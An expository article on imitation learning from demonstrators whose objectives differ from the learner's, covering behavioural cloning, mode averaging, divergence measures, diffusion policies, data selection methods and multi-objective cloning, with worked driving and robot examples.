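# What goes wrong when a learner imitates agents whose objectives differ from its own

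## Learning from agents who want something else

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recordings of other agents. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to write down as a rule or a score. An early success was ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s that learned to turn images into driving commands. It drove a vehicle across North America, according to Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that modern large-scale robot control still relies mainly on imitation learning.

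The system in training is the learner, and the agents in the recordings are the demonstrators. Much of the literature calls them experts, which assumes that they perform well. A demonstration is a sequence of situations and actions with no reward labels, so it shows what the demonstrator did but not what it was trying to achieve or how well it succeeded. Researchers usually fill that gap with an assumption. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states explicitly that the demonstrator provides "optimal, or at least good, behavior", so nobody needs to specify a reward.

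A person who shows a robot how to fold a shirt has presumably adopted the robot's task, but a stranger in traffic has not. *CLIC* (2019), on agents that learn to control objects, dealt with demonstrators that may act independently of the learner, with unknown intentions, and provide useful examples only by coincidence. It reported very little earlier work on imitating them. Even deliberate demonstrators may have their own goals. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) allows that a human expert may be optimising a different reward from the learner's. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) argue that the datasets used to train language models and robots typically come from many operators, each with distinct and often unstated priorities.

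In this setting, the learner has its own objective, does not know the demonstrators' goals or skill, and learns from recordings that contain no rewards.

### What cloning optimises

A few definitions make the difficulty exact. A state *s* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action *a* is what an agent does in it. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward r(s, a) is a number that scores an action in a state, and it is how researchers write down an objective. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. The expected return of a policy is the discounted total it collects on average, over the chance in its own choices and in the world:

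J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high J by trial and error. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation learning as having the same states, actions and way the world responds, but no reward.

The simplest method that remains is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as a prediction exercise. Given a dataset D of recorded pairs (s, a), it looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

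maximise over π: the sum of log π(a | s) over all (s, a) in D

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common substitute is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, gives both versions and observes that this framework leaves the task's objectives "encoded implicitly" in the behaviour.

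The sum does not include the learner's reward. Burnwal and colleagues write the same objective as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between demonstrator and learner, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If training reduces the divergence to zero, the learner acts as the demonstrator does, and its expected return is whatever that behaviour earns under the learner's own reward. That return may be high or zero, and the training error is the same in both cases.

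### A hundred vans at a junction

Suppose a delivery vehicle must go straight on at a junction where all 100 vans in its training data turned, 60 of them left and 40 right.

Cloning maximizes 60 log π(left) + 40 log π(right) over three probabilities that sum to one. Any probability on "straight on" reduces what is left for the other two and adds nothing to the objective, so its best value is zero. The other two match the recorded frequencies, which gives 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right.

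Suppose the learner's reward is 1 for going straight on and 0 for anything else. The table compares the clone with some other policies. The loss is the average of −ln π over the recorded vans, and lower is better.

| Policy at the junction | Left | Right | Straight on | Cloning loss | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the vans | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Uniform guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
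| Straight on half the time | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 0.50 |
| Always straight on | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

Cloning ranks these policies in exactly the wrong order. The vehicle would do better by guessing than by copying the vans, and the policy it needs gets the worst possible score because it gives probability zero to everything the vans did. The clone matches the vans perfectly, so its loss of 0.67 comes from the unpredictability of the vans themselves, not from imperfect training. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million vans in the same proportions would give the same three losses.

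Low training error can accompany poor performance even when objectives don't conflict. Park and Levine trained simulated robots on scripted demonstrations of the same tasks the robots had to do. Policies that received the same information at different input scales had almost identical training and validation errors but differed substantially in task performance. Park and Levine attribute this to the policies generalising differently to states outside the data. The problem there is copying poorly in new states, whereas the clone at the junction copies perfectly and still gets zero return.

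Much of what those recordings show is still useful. As the vans approach the junction, they keep to their lane, slow down and give way to pedestrians, and a vehicle going straight on needs to do the same. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' method uses this kind of overlap. It pools the data in states where no two demonstrators have acted differently and keeps the data separate where they have. A learner can also learn from demonstrators that do badly. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review, points out that agents can learn to avoid unsafe states by observing the experience of others. A van skidding on a wet bend, for example, shows the learner a danger to avoid, wherever the van was going.

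However, agreement among the van drivers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learner may not share whatever the drivers have in common. If all 100 drivers creep over the stop line because their employer pays them by the parcel, the data contain no disagreement that would reveal the problem.

A learner that receives its own reward during training is much better placed than one that only imitates. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and Piot (2017) showed in simple scenarios that such a learner can benefit from another agent even when it observes only that agent's effects on their shared environment. Its incentive to use what it saw came from its own reward, which in that design was correlated with the other agent's behaviour. A vehicle trained this way could discover that turning left brings it no reward, which a clone has no opportunity to learn.

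### How objectives come apart

The vans differ from the learner simply in having another target. Imitating them therefore does harm mainly at the points where the routes part, and between those points the demonstrations may be as good as any.

Demonstrators can also care about the same things as the learner but weigh them differently. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give the example of two drivers, one who prioritizes speed and one who prioritizes safety. Formally, the reward becomes a list of numbers, one for speed and one for safety, and each agent adds them up using its own weights. These weights may slightly affect every following distance and every response to an amber light, so a learner with different weights that copies the driver makes small errors throughout the drive, not just at one junction.

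A demonstrator may also want everything the learner should want, plus something of its own. The driver paid by the parcel, for example, has the learner's reward plus a term for finishing early. Most of his driving would not reveal the extra term, because it is visible only where it conflicts with the rest of his reward.

Finally, the two objectives can be opposed, so that whatever raises the demonstrator's return lowers the learner's. A rival firm's driver who knows that the vehicle is following him might lead it away from its customer. The better the driver is at his job, the worse the vehicle does by copying him.

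That last point gives a rough test for separating a difference in goals from a lack of skill. If copying the demonstrator would become more useful to the learner as he got better at what he is trying to do, the problem is skill; otherwise, it is a difference in goals. For example, a van driver who improves will turn left more smoothly, which doesn't help a vehicle that has to go straight on.

Much of the work on imperfect demonstrators concerns skill alone. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, make the assumption explicit. Their demonstrators all share one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, and demonstrator *i* differs from the others only in a number αᵢ, the probability that any given piece of his data came from the optimal one:

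dataᵢ = αᵢ × optimal + (1 − αᵢ) × suboptimal

The learner does not know the values of α. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, then use its predictions to estimate how likely each pair is to be optimal. On simulated control tasks, this method outperformed existing ones even when every α was between 0.05 and 0.15, and performed almost as well as training on the optimal data alone.

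The result is impressive, but it depends on there being one right way to act. Applied to the vans, the model would have to treat one of the turns as a mistake, even though both groups may have driven faultlessly to their own destinations. Even with shared goals, the method needs at least one query to an expert, because the recordings alone don't show which of the two components is the good one. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also varied the experts' skill, and novices with their own reward gained from watching imperfect experts as well as near-optimal ones. Neither result applies directly to demonstrators who are competent but have a different goal from the learner.

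### Inferring the goal, and leaving the data behind

Instead of copying actions, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. Burnwal and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The vans, for example, may turn left to reach a depot or to avoid roadworks. Even when the inference succeeds, it recovers the demonstrator's reward, so a learner that maximises it will drive to the depot more efficiently than the vans did. The method is still useful because it separates the goal from the habits. A designer who can see "reach the depot" and "keep clear of pedestrians" as separate terms can delete the first and keep the second.

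The other complication is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts. It arises even when the learner and the demonstrators have the same objective. A small steering error takes a cloned policy slightly outside the recorded positions, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. Burnwal and colleagues note that ample demonstrations can address this, at a cost. Different objectives add a shift that more recordings of the same demonstrators will not fix. When the vehicle goes straight on, as its own objective requires, it enters a road where no van in the data has ever driven.

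### Four failures

The vans can illustrate each way that imitation goes wrong when objectives differ. If the learner predicts a steering angle by squared error, and left and right turns are 90 degrees each, its best prediction is the mean, 18 degrees left of straight on, which no van chose and which points at the kerb. If it predicts the turns correctly, it may adopt the drivers' goal and go to a depot it has no reason to visit. If its inputs include the indicator lamp, it may learn to turn because the lamp is lit, even though the driver lit the lamp after deciding to turn. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. And if the drivers, who are paid by the parcel, crept over the stop line to save time, the learner may do the same without sharing their reason to hurry.

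## Robots that average between two ways round an obstacle

Suppose 100 drivers in the training data meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. Sixty steer left round it, 40 steer right, and all of them get past. We can code a left turn as −1, a right turn as +1, and driving straight into the obstacle as 0. The demonstrations have two modes, or distinct ways of acting.

A policy that outputs one steering value, *a*, and learns by squared error has to minimise

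L(a) = 0.6(a + 1)² + 0.4(a − 1)²

The slope of this function is 1.2(a + 1) + 0.8(a − 1), or 2a + 0.4, which is zero at a = −0.2. The learner therefore steers slightly left of centre and hits the obstacle. This action has the lowest possible loss, 0.96, compared with 1.6 for copying the left turn and 2.4 for copying the right turn. Researchers call this problem mode averaging.

For any recorded actions with mean μ and variance V, the average squared error of predicting *a* is V + (a − μ)². The learner can't change V, so it minimizes the error by predicting the mean. Predicting the mean is harmless when everyone steers in roughly the same way. It can also be harmless when they steer differently, if there is nothing to hit in between.

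Adding randomness doesn't help much if the policy still has only one peak. The bell curve (Gaussian) that best fits the steering data has mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.98. If the obstacle blocks everything from −0.5 to 0.5, about 38% of the actions drawn from that curve hit it. Minimizing absolute error works better here, because the best prediction is then the median, −1. But with a 50/50 split, every value from −1 to +1 has the same absolute error, including those that hit the obstacle.

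This can happen even when all the drivers want the same thing. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of multiple modes: different styles, equally good choices, and factors that the learner cannot observe. A driver's destination is usually one of those unobserved factors, so differences in the drivers' objectives can lead the learner into a collision that none of them wanted.

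### Three measures of mismatch

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, traced the crash to the way a learner measures its distance from the demonstrators. Let p(x) be the probability that the demonstrators take action x, and q(x) the probability that the learner does. Three common measures are:

- forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p‖q) = the sum over x of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]
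- reverse KL divergence: KL(q‖p) = the sum over x of q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]
- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q

Behavioural cloning minimises forward KL divergence, which is averaged over the demonstrators' actions. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action they took, but giving probability to an action they never took increases it only by leaving less for the actions they did take. A policy with one peak therefore spreads to cover both routes round the obstacle and whatever lies between them.

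Reverse KL averages over the learner's actions instead. Leaving out the right turn adds little to the divergence, but taking any action that no demonstrator took makes it infinite, so the best policy keeps to one or more of the modes. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, and minimising it can produce either a policy that covers every mode or one that leaves some out. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises this divergence by training a policy against a classifier that tries to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'.

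Ke and colleagues tested the difference on a problem with one state and three actions. The demonstrator picks *a* and *b* equally often and never picks *c*. The learner must choose one of three policies: A always picks *a*, B always picks *b*, and M mixes all three actions. If M picks *c* 40% of the time and *a* and *b* 30% each, the divergences are as follows (B has the same values as A).

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
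|---|---|---|---|
| A (always *a*) | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| M (30% *a*, 30% *b*, 40% *c*) | 0.51 | infinite | 0.16 |

Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon both select M, the only policy that takes the action the demonstrator avoids. If M picked *c* 80% of the time, its Jensen–Shannon value would rise to 0.42 and that measure would select A, but forward KL would still select M. Ke and colleagues found the same general pattern when they varied M's probabilities, and again in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. In the grid, reverse KL selected a route round one side, while the other two measures selected a policy that interpolated between the routes.

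Their larger experiments, on simulated robots, are weaker evidence about averaging because the demonstrators were trained policies with a single mode, which left nothing to average. Reverse KL earned more reward than GAIL on three of the six robots and about the same on the others. Both algorithms converged reliably only after Ke and colleagues mixed in the true reward with a weight of 20%, and a learner with unlabelled recordings does not have that reward.

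The divergence is also hard to measure in practice. Recordings don't show how likely a demonstrator would have been to take an action that only the learner tries, so the algorithm has to run its policy during training and estimate the divergence. Ke and colleagues concede that estimating it correctly may take exponentially many samples.

Blessing, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Information Maximizing Curriculum*, obtained similar mode-seeking behaviour from recordings alone. Their method lets the policy ignore data it cannot fit. Training alternates between weighting each recorded action in proportion to π(a | s) raised to the power 1/η and refitting the policy to the weighted data. A very large η gives every action the same weight, as in ordinary cloning, while a small η concentrates the weight on actions the policy already predicts well.

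With the obstacle data, a Gaussian policy with variance 0.5, and η = 1, the ordinary fit starts with a mean of −0.2. The left turns are closer to that value than the right turns, so they get more weight, and the next fit moves the mean to −0.54. The mean then moves to −0.86 and eventually settles near −0.97. The learner now passes safely on the left, and the 40 drivers who went right have little effect on the fit.

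To recover the different ways round an obstacle, Blessing and colleagues train several policies at once, each with its own weights, and add a term that discourages two policies from specializing in the same recordings. A small network then selects the policy to use in a new situation. They report better performance than existing methods on simulated control tasks with human demonstrators.

### Policies with more than one peak

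Covering both modes is dangerous only if the policy must also cover the gap between them. A mixture policy with one narrow peak at −1, weighted 0.6, and another at +1, weighted 0.4, fits the drivers almost perfectly under any of the three divergences. But the designer has to decide how many peaks to allow, and a robot arm may have many more than two ways to reach for a cup.

Diffusion policies don't need that decision. In training, the computer takes a recorded action A₀ and adds random noise Z, scaled by a noise level σ:

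noisy action = A₀ + σZ

A network learns to predict A₀ from the noisy action, the situation and the noise level. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the network's prediction at each step.

The network usually learns by squared error, the same loss that caused the crash. Its best prediction is still an average, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced the noisy value it is given. Suppose that value is −0.4. When σ = 10, it carries almost no information about the original action, and the best prediction is about −0.20, the old average. When σ = 0.5, the original action was a left turn with a probability of 97%, and the best prediction is −0.95. The predictions therefore stay near the middle in the early steps and move to one side in the later ones.

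Datres and colleagues tested how well such policies keep their modes apart on four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 correct routes. Plain regression followed the average path and failed completely on all four. A flow policy, a close relative of a diffusion policy, succeeded in 100% of runs with 2 routes and 99% with 4. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the policies that could represent several modes found nearly all of them but reached the goal in only 37% to 52% of runs.

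Datres and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. If a network maps noise to actions smoothly, some noise will produce actions that fall between two modes, and the only way to shrink that region of noise is to make the function steeper. They proved a limit on how many well-separated modes a function of given steepness can represent. In the 16-route tasks, the measured steepness was lower and the invalid region much larger than in the tasks the policy solved.

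They also trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two ways. Regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy collapsed onto a single grasp during training but succeeded 85% of the time. When either way of doing a task works, a robot can succeed by learning only one, as long as it doesn't average the two.

### Is that why diffusion policies work?

Diffusion and flow policies have often outperformed regression on robot tasks, and many researchers attributed this to their ability to represent several modes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues dispute that explanation in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). They gave regression policies the same network architectures as flow policies and compared the two across 28 benchmarks. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that required high precision.

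Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues then looked for the modes directly by drawing many actions from flow policies in situations that seemed ambiguous, such as when the robot could push a block round either side. They found one cluster of actions each time. They also replaced the policy's random action with the mean of 64 samples, which should ruin performance if the samples fall into separate modes. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on a pushing task, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

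A further test removed randomness from the demonstrations by having a trained policy record them again deterministically. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that multiple modes cannot explain the whole gap, but they also call the narrowing slight. With the original human data, flow scored 78% and regression 58%, so the gap fell from 20 points to 8. Removing hidden modes could account for a good part of that change, but it is hard to say how much because the new demonstrations also differed from the human ones in other ways.

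I find their other result harder to explain away.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues built a policy that predicts an action in two steps, with noise added during training but not when the robot acts. It always gives the same action in the same situation, so it cannot represent two modes, yet it roughly matched the flow policies. On the hardest part of LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, it scored 82.2%, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. They conclude that flow's advantage over regression comes from combining noise in training with step-by-step refinement.

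They think the modes are missing because robot observations contain so much detail that two conflicting actions rarely occur in nearly identical situations. A regression policy can then learn to switch sharply from left to right as the scene changes slightly. They agree that regression averages conflicting actions when the data contain them for the same situation.

Datres and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, estimated the number of modes per situation at between 1.0 and 1.2 in five standard simulation benchmarks, compared with about 2.3 in their tissue-grasping data over a long enough stretch of actions. Regression was competitive on the benchmarks but useless on the tissue. The two groups agree on most of the facts, and the popular explanation looks wrong for the standard benchmarks. But the people who recorded those benchmarks were all doing the assigned task, so the data lack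 the conflict that arises when drivers at the same junction have different destinations.

Even when demonstrations conflict, a diffusion policy may not handle the conflict well. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained policies often concentrate on one mode per observation, and attributes this to how researchers build datasets. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a driving policy could express conflicting left and right decisions but was inconsistent when it drove through a city without a route. The paper proposes adding a regression branch during training and dropping it when the car drives.

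### Several people teaching one robot

Human teachers create modes without noticing. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, describe two people teaching a robot to put a nut on a peg. Both want the same result, but one moves across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moves down and then across.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a base policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added demonstrations from another person and retrained. The table shows average success rates in per cent over three training runs. "Filtered" means they removed the incompatible data before retraining.

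| Training data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base operator only | 38.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 |
| Plus operator 1 | 54.3 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| Plus operator 1, filtered | 61.0 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| Plus operator 4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Plus operator 4, filtered | 37.3 | 13.3 | 4.0 |

On the two nut tasks, operator 1 had also supplied the base data. On the hammer task, success fell from 24.7% to 4.0% when only 5 demonstrations from operator 4 were added to a base of 25. The operators also differed in skill, so conflicting styles may not explain all of the decline in success.

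To detect incompatible data, Gandhi and colleagues compared each new action with what the base policy would have done. They trained five copies of the policy and treated a state as familiar if the copies agreed with each other. In a familiar state, the compatibility score was

1 − (predicted action − new action)² / λ

with a minimum of zero, where λ is a threshold that they set using demonstrations known to be incompatible. In an unfamiliar state, every action scored 1, because the base policy had nothing reliable to compare it with.

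Gandhi and colleagues write that filtering made the results at least as good as the base policy. That is roughly true of the nut tasks, but on the hammer task filtering did not improve the result for operator 4, which stayed more than 20 points below the base policy.

Intervening earlier worked better. New teachers watched five runs of the base policy, then saw a green or red signal as they demonstrated. If more than 5% of a demonstration was incompatible, the system rejected it and showed the teacher where it had diverged, alongside a compatible example. Demonstrations collected this way raised success by up to 25%, whereas those collected without guidance lowered it by as much as 20%.

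This works because the base operator is doing what the robot should do. The score measures agreement with whoever taught first, so if that teacher's objective differed from the learner's, the system would reject people demonstrating the right task.

### Selecting demonstrations by their results

An engineer can also select demonstrations by how much they help the robot succeed when it acts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method for this called CUPID, first presented in *CUPID* (2025). The robot runs its trained policy repeatedly, and each run scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. CUPID then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each run, using influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. A demonstration's value is its influence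 on those actions multiplied by the run's score, averaged over the runs. The engineer removes the demonstrations with the lowest values and retrains the policy.

In one of Agia's experiments, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved. Agia then redistributed the mass inside the bin. This made sliding unreliable, but the robot could not see the change. The original diffusion policy slid the bin in every run and always failed. When CUPID selected the data, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 runs.

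Methods that scored demonstrations by consistency did badly here. Picking up the bin involves more variable movements than sliding it, so these methods rated the useful demonstrations as low quality, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin.

CUPID's advantage is that its scores come from the learner's own task. But to get them, someone has to run the robot, risking collisions, and record whether it succeeded. Imitation from unlabelled recordings was supposed to avoid this work.

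### Learning the grip without the goal

Removing demonstrations also throws away what was good in them. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) keep the unsuitable data but train on it only at certain noise levels. They found that a diffusion policy learns its overall plan at high noise and its fine movements at low noise. Heavy noise hides the details of a movement, so jerky demonstrations with a good plan are safe to use there. At low noise, the network mainly uses neighbouring moments in the movement, so it can learn how to grip a block from a demonstration that takes the block to the wrong place.

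Wei and colleagues' task-mismatch test separates these skills. A robot had to put red blocks in the left bin and blue blocks in the right one. It had 50 demonstrations of the correct task and 200 in which the demonstrator sorted the colours the opposite way. They measured how many blocks reached any bin, and how many of those reached the correct one.

| Training method | Placed in a bin | Of those, correct bin | Overall success |
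|---|---|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations only | 61.9% | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| Opposite demonstrations only | 83.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Both, at all noise levels | 87.2% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Both, opposite data at low noise only | 95.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

Training on everything made the robot better at handling blocks and much worse at sorting them. Discarding the opposite data fixed the sorting but left the robot clumsy. Using the opposite data only at low noise gave it nearly all of both skills. In a further check, the policy used only the opposite data at low noise and only the correct data at higher noise. It still placed 93.8% of the blocks, and 97.9% of those went to the correct place.

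This is unusually direct evidence that a learner can take a skill from demonstrators without taking their goal. The method also worked on real robots with Open X-Embodiment, a large and uneven collection of robot recordings. In a tower-building task, it built towers up to 33% taller than those built by a policy that trained on all the data at every noise level.

But Wei and colleagues told the algorithm which 50 demonstrations were correct. Their method needs the user to divide the data this way and to choose noise levels, either by trial or with a classifier trained on the two groups. A learner that doesn't know what its demonstrators wanted starts without that division.

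### Sixty per cent left

Keeping several modes is useful if something later selects between them. *From Noise to Control* (2026) sets up tests of this kind, in which barriers block some of the demonstrated movements and the robot has to use another. Without such a selection, the training data determine which mode the robot uses.

Suppose the learner can reach its destination only by turning right at the obstacle. Like the clone of the vans, a perfect diffusion policy reproduces the recorded frequencies, so it always avoids the obstacle but turns left, the wrong way, 60% of the time. Minimizing reverse KL makes this worse for a policy limited to a single turn. The divergence from the drivers is 0.51 for always turning left and 0.92 for always turning right, so the policy always turns left and never reaches the destination. With either method, the learner would turn right more often only if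 more of the drivers had wanted to.

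## Two experts with different priorities in one dataset

A learner that copies both groups of drivers gets past a single obstacle, even if it often goes the wrong way. On a longer trip it chooses again at every step, and switching between two competent drivers can leave it much worse off than following either one throughout.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues study this case. Each of the two objectives has its own reward, so a policy's expected return is a pair, J(π) = (J₁, J₂). Suppose three drivers score (9, 3), (6, 7) and (5, 5) for speed and safety. The driver with (6, 7) dominates the one with (5, 5) by scoring higher on both, so nobody who values both speed and safety would choose (5, 5), whatever weights they put on the two. Neither (9, 3) nor (6, 7) dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal. The returns of all the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

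The demonstrators in this setting are all on the front, but at different points.

### Dominated with infinite data

Cloning the pooled recordings of such experts can produce a dominated policy, however many recordings there are. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a task and a policy π* for which

Jᵢ(π*) ≥ Jᵢ(clone) + 1/(3(1 − γ)) for every objective i

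No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) on any objective, so the clone loses a third of the maximum on all of them. With γ = 0.9, it loses 3.33 out of a possible 10.

The proof needs only one state and three actions. An example would be a courier firm that makes the same choice every hour. A van full of letters earns (1, 0) on the two objectives, a van full of parcels earns (0, 1), and a mixed load earns (5/6, 5/6). One expert always carries letters and the other always carries parcels, and both are Pareto-optimal. The clone does each half the time, so it earns 5 on each objective when γ = 0.9. The mixed load would earn 8.33 on each, but neither expert ever carried one, so the clone gives it zero probability however much data there is, as with going straight on at the junction.

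This is a worst case, and not every task has a mixed load that does better than the clone. If the mixed load here earned only 0.4 on each objective, nothing would dominate the clone.

### Changing drivers at every step

The courier clone earns the same whether it picks an expert once or picks again every hour, but this is no longer true when each action changes the learner's position.

Suppose a street has a goal at each end, 10 steps from the middle. One driver always heads for the left end and the other always heads for the right, and the recordings contain both drivers equally often at every position. A learner starts in the middle with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Reaching an end gives a reward of 1 under the objective of the driver who heads there.

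If the learner picks one driver at random and follows him for the whole trip, it reaches his end in 10 steps. Each objective gets

½ × 0.9¹⁰ = ½ × 0.349 = 0.174

But a clone that sees only its current position can't follow one driver. At every position, the data are split evenly between left and right, so the clone chooses again at random at each step and wanders.

To find what the wandering is worth, let W(x) be the expected discounted value, from position *x*, of reaching either end. Each step costs a factor of 0.9 and leads left or right with equal probability, so

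W(x) = 0.45 W(x − 1) + 0.45 W(x + 1), with W(−10) = W(10) = 1

Powers of a number *z* solve this equation if 0.45z² − z + 0.45 = 0, which gives z = 1.595 or its reciprocal, 0.627. The combination that equals 1 at both ends is

W(x) = (zˣ + z⁻ˣ) / (z¹⁰ + z⁻¹⁰)

In the middle, this is 2/106.9, or 0.0187. Each end is equally likely, so each objective gets half of that, about 0.009.

| Policy from the middle of the street | Left objective | Right objective |
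|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.349 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.349 |
| One driver per trip | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| Coin toss at every step | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Coin toss in the middle, then straight on | 0.174 | 0.174 |

The clone earns 0.009, about a nineteenth of what it would earn by choosing one driver and sticking with that choice. It takes 100 steps on average to reach an end, and most of its earnings come from unusually short walks.

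The bottom row of the table shows that tossing one coin in the middle loses nothing, so randomness itself isn't the problem. The clone would learn that policy if every recorded trip had started in the middle, since the data to the right of centre would then contain only the driver heading right. It does worse because each driver also travels through the other's side, and how much worse depends on how heavily delayed rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9999, the wandering clone would get 0.495 on each objective, almost as much as the 0.4995 from choosing once.

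### Pooling only where nobody disagrees

Training a separate clone for each driver avoids the random walk, but each clone then has to learn everything from one driver's recordings, including things that all drivers do alike. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose a compromise called Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC). It works as follows:

1. Start with a separate dataset for each expert.
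2. Find every state that appears in at least two experts' data with different actions. These are the diverging states.
3. Combine all the datasets and delete every record of a diverging state. What remains is the common data.
4. For each expert, train one policy by behavioural cloning on the common data plus that expert's own data.

A state also counts as common if only one expert visited it. MA-BC therefore pools data wherever the experts have no recorded disagreement, which is a weaker condition than requiring them to agree.

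The idea came from a result about the shape of the Pareto front. If a straight edge of the front joins two policies' returns, changing one policy's action in one state at a time can turn it into the other without leaving the front. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues infer that Pareto-optimal experts probably agree in many states. Their theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the number of changes can be as large as the number of states. Such an edge joins the returns of the two drivers on the street, yet they disagree at all 19 positions between the goals. MA-BC could pool nothing at those positions and would return "always left" and "always right".

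How much data the method needs depends on the number of shared states *S*, where all the experts act alike, and the number of disputed states *K*. Let N be the total number of recorded state-action pairs and Nᵢ the number from expert *i*. On average over the data, no policy beats expert *i*'s copy on every objective by more than

ε = C × S / (e(1 − γ)²N) + K / (e(1 − γ)²Nᵢ)

where e is 2.718. C measures how much more often expert *i* visits a shared state than the pooled data do, taking the state where this ratio is largest.

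Suppose there are 1,000 states, the experts disagree on 20 of them, and γ = 0.9. If the experts visit the shared states equally often, C = 1. To guarantee an ε of 0.5, separate cloning needs about 73,600 records from each expert under the same analysis. MA-BC needs about 37,500 from each of two experts, or 8,700 from each of ten. With two experts and equal amounts of data, MA-BC can at best halve the number of records the guarantee requires from each expert.

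If the other experts never visit some shared state, C rises to N/Nᵢ and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, so no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid this dependence in the worst case.

### Mazes, treasure and a quadcopter

They tested MA-BC on three small simulated worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. In the Slippery Y-Maze, a stem leads to a fork, with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every action in the stem carries a 10% risk of ending the trip with nothing.

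The data for each world came from two experts with opposite priorities, such as one that sought only gold and one that sought only gems. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues measured how far each learned policy fell below the Pareto front and averaged the results over 100 trials. Policies cloned from the pooled data never reached the front, even with larger datasets. Cloning each expert separately did reach it, and MA-BC reached it with less data. MA-BC's advantage grew when the experts started from more varied positions, because their paths then overlapped more.

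Deep Sea Treasure shows the same kind of failure as the street example. The pooled clone randomized in every state where the experts disagreed. The nearest Pareto-optimal policy randomized in only one state, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

MA-BC made mistakes there when it had very little data. With five recorded trips from each expert, its copy of the time-saving expert borrowed some of the treasure hunter's moves that led away from the nearest treasure, because no recorded trip contradicted them. With 50 trips from each, the time-saving expert had visited most of the places where those moves occurred, so MA-BC detected the conflicts and dropped the borrowed moves.

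This correction requires both experts to visit exactly the same state, which practically never happens when states are continuous. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore used a looser rule for a simulated quadcopter. A copy could borrow a record from the other expert if its own expert had a record at a state within distance δ and the two actions differed by no more than L times the distance between the states. L is the fastest rate at which the expert's action changes with the state.

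One quadcopter expert favoured speed and the other saved energy. When data were scarce, a large δ helped the copy of the energy-saving expert. With more data, the harm from wrongly borrowed actions outweighed the benefit of the extra records, and the best δ became smaller. A wrongly borrowed record pulls the copy's action towards a value between the two experts' actions, as in mode averaging.

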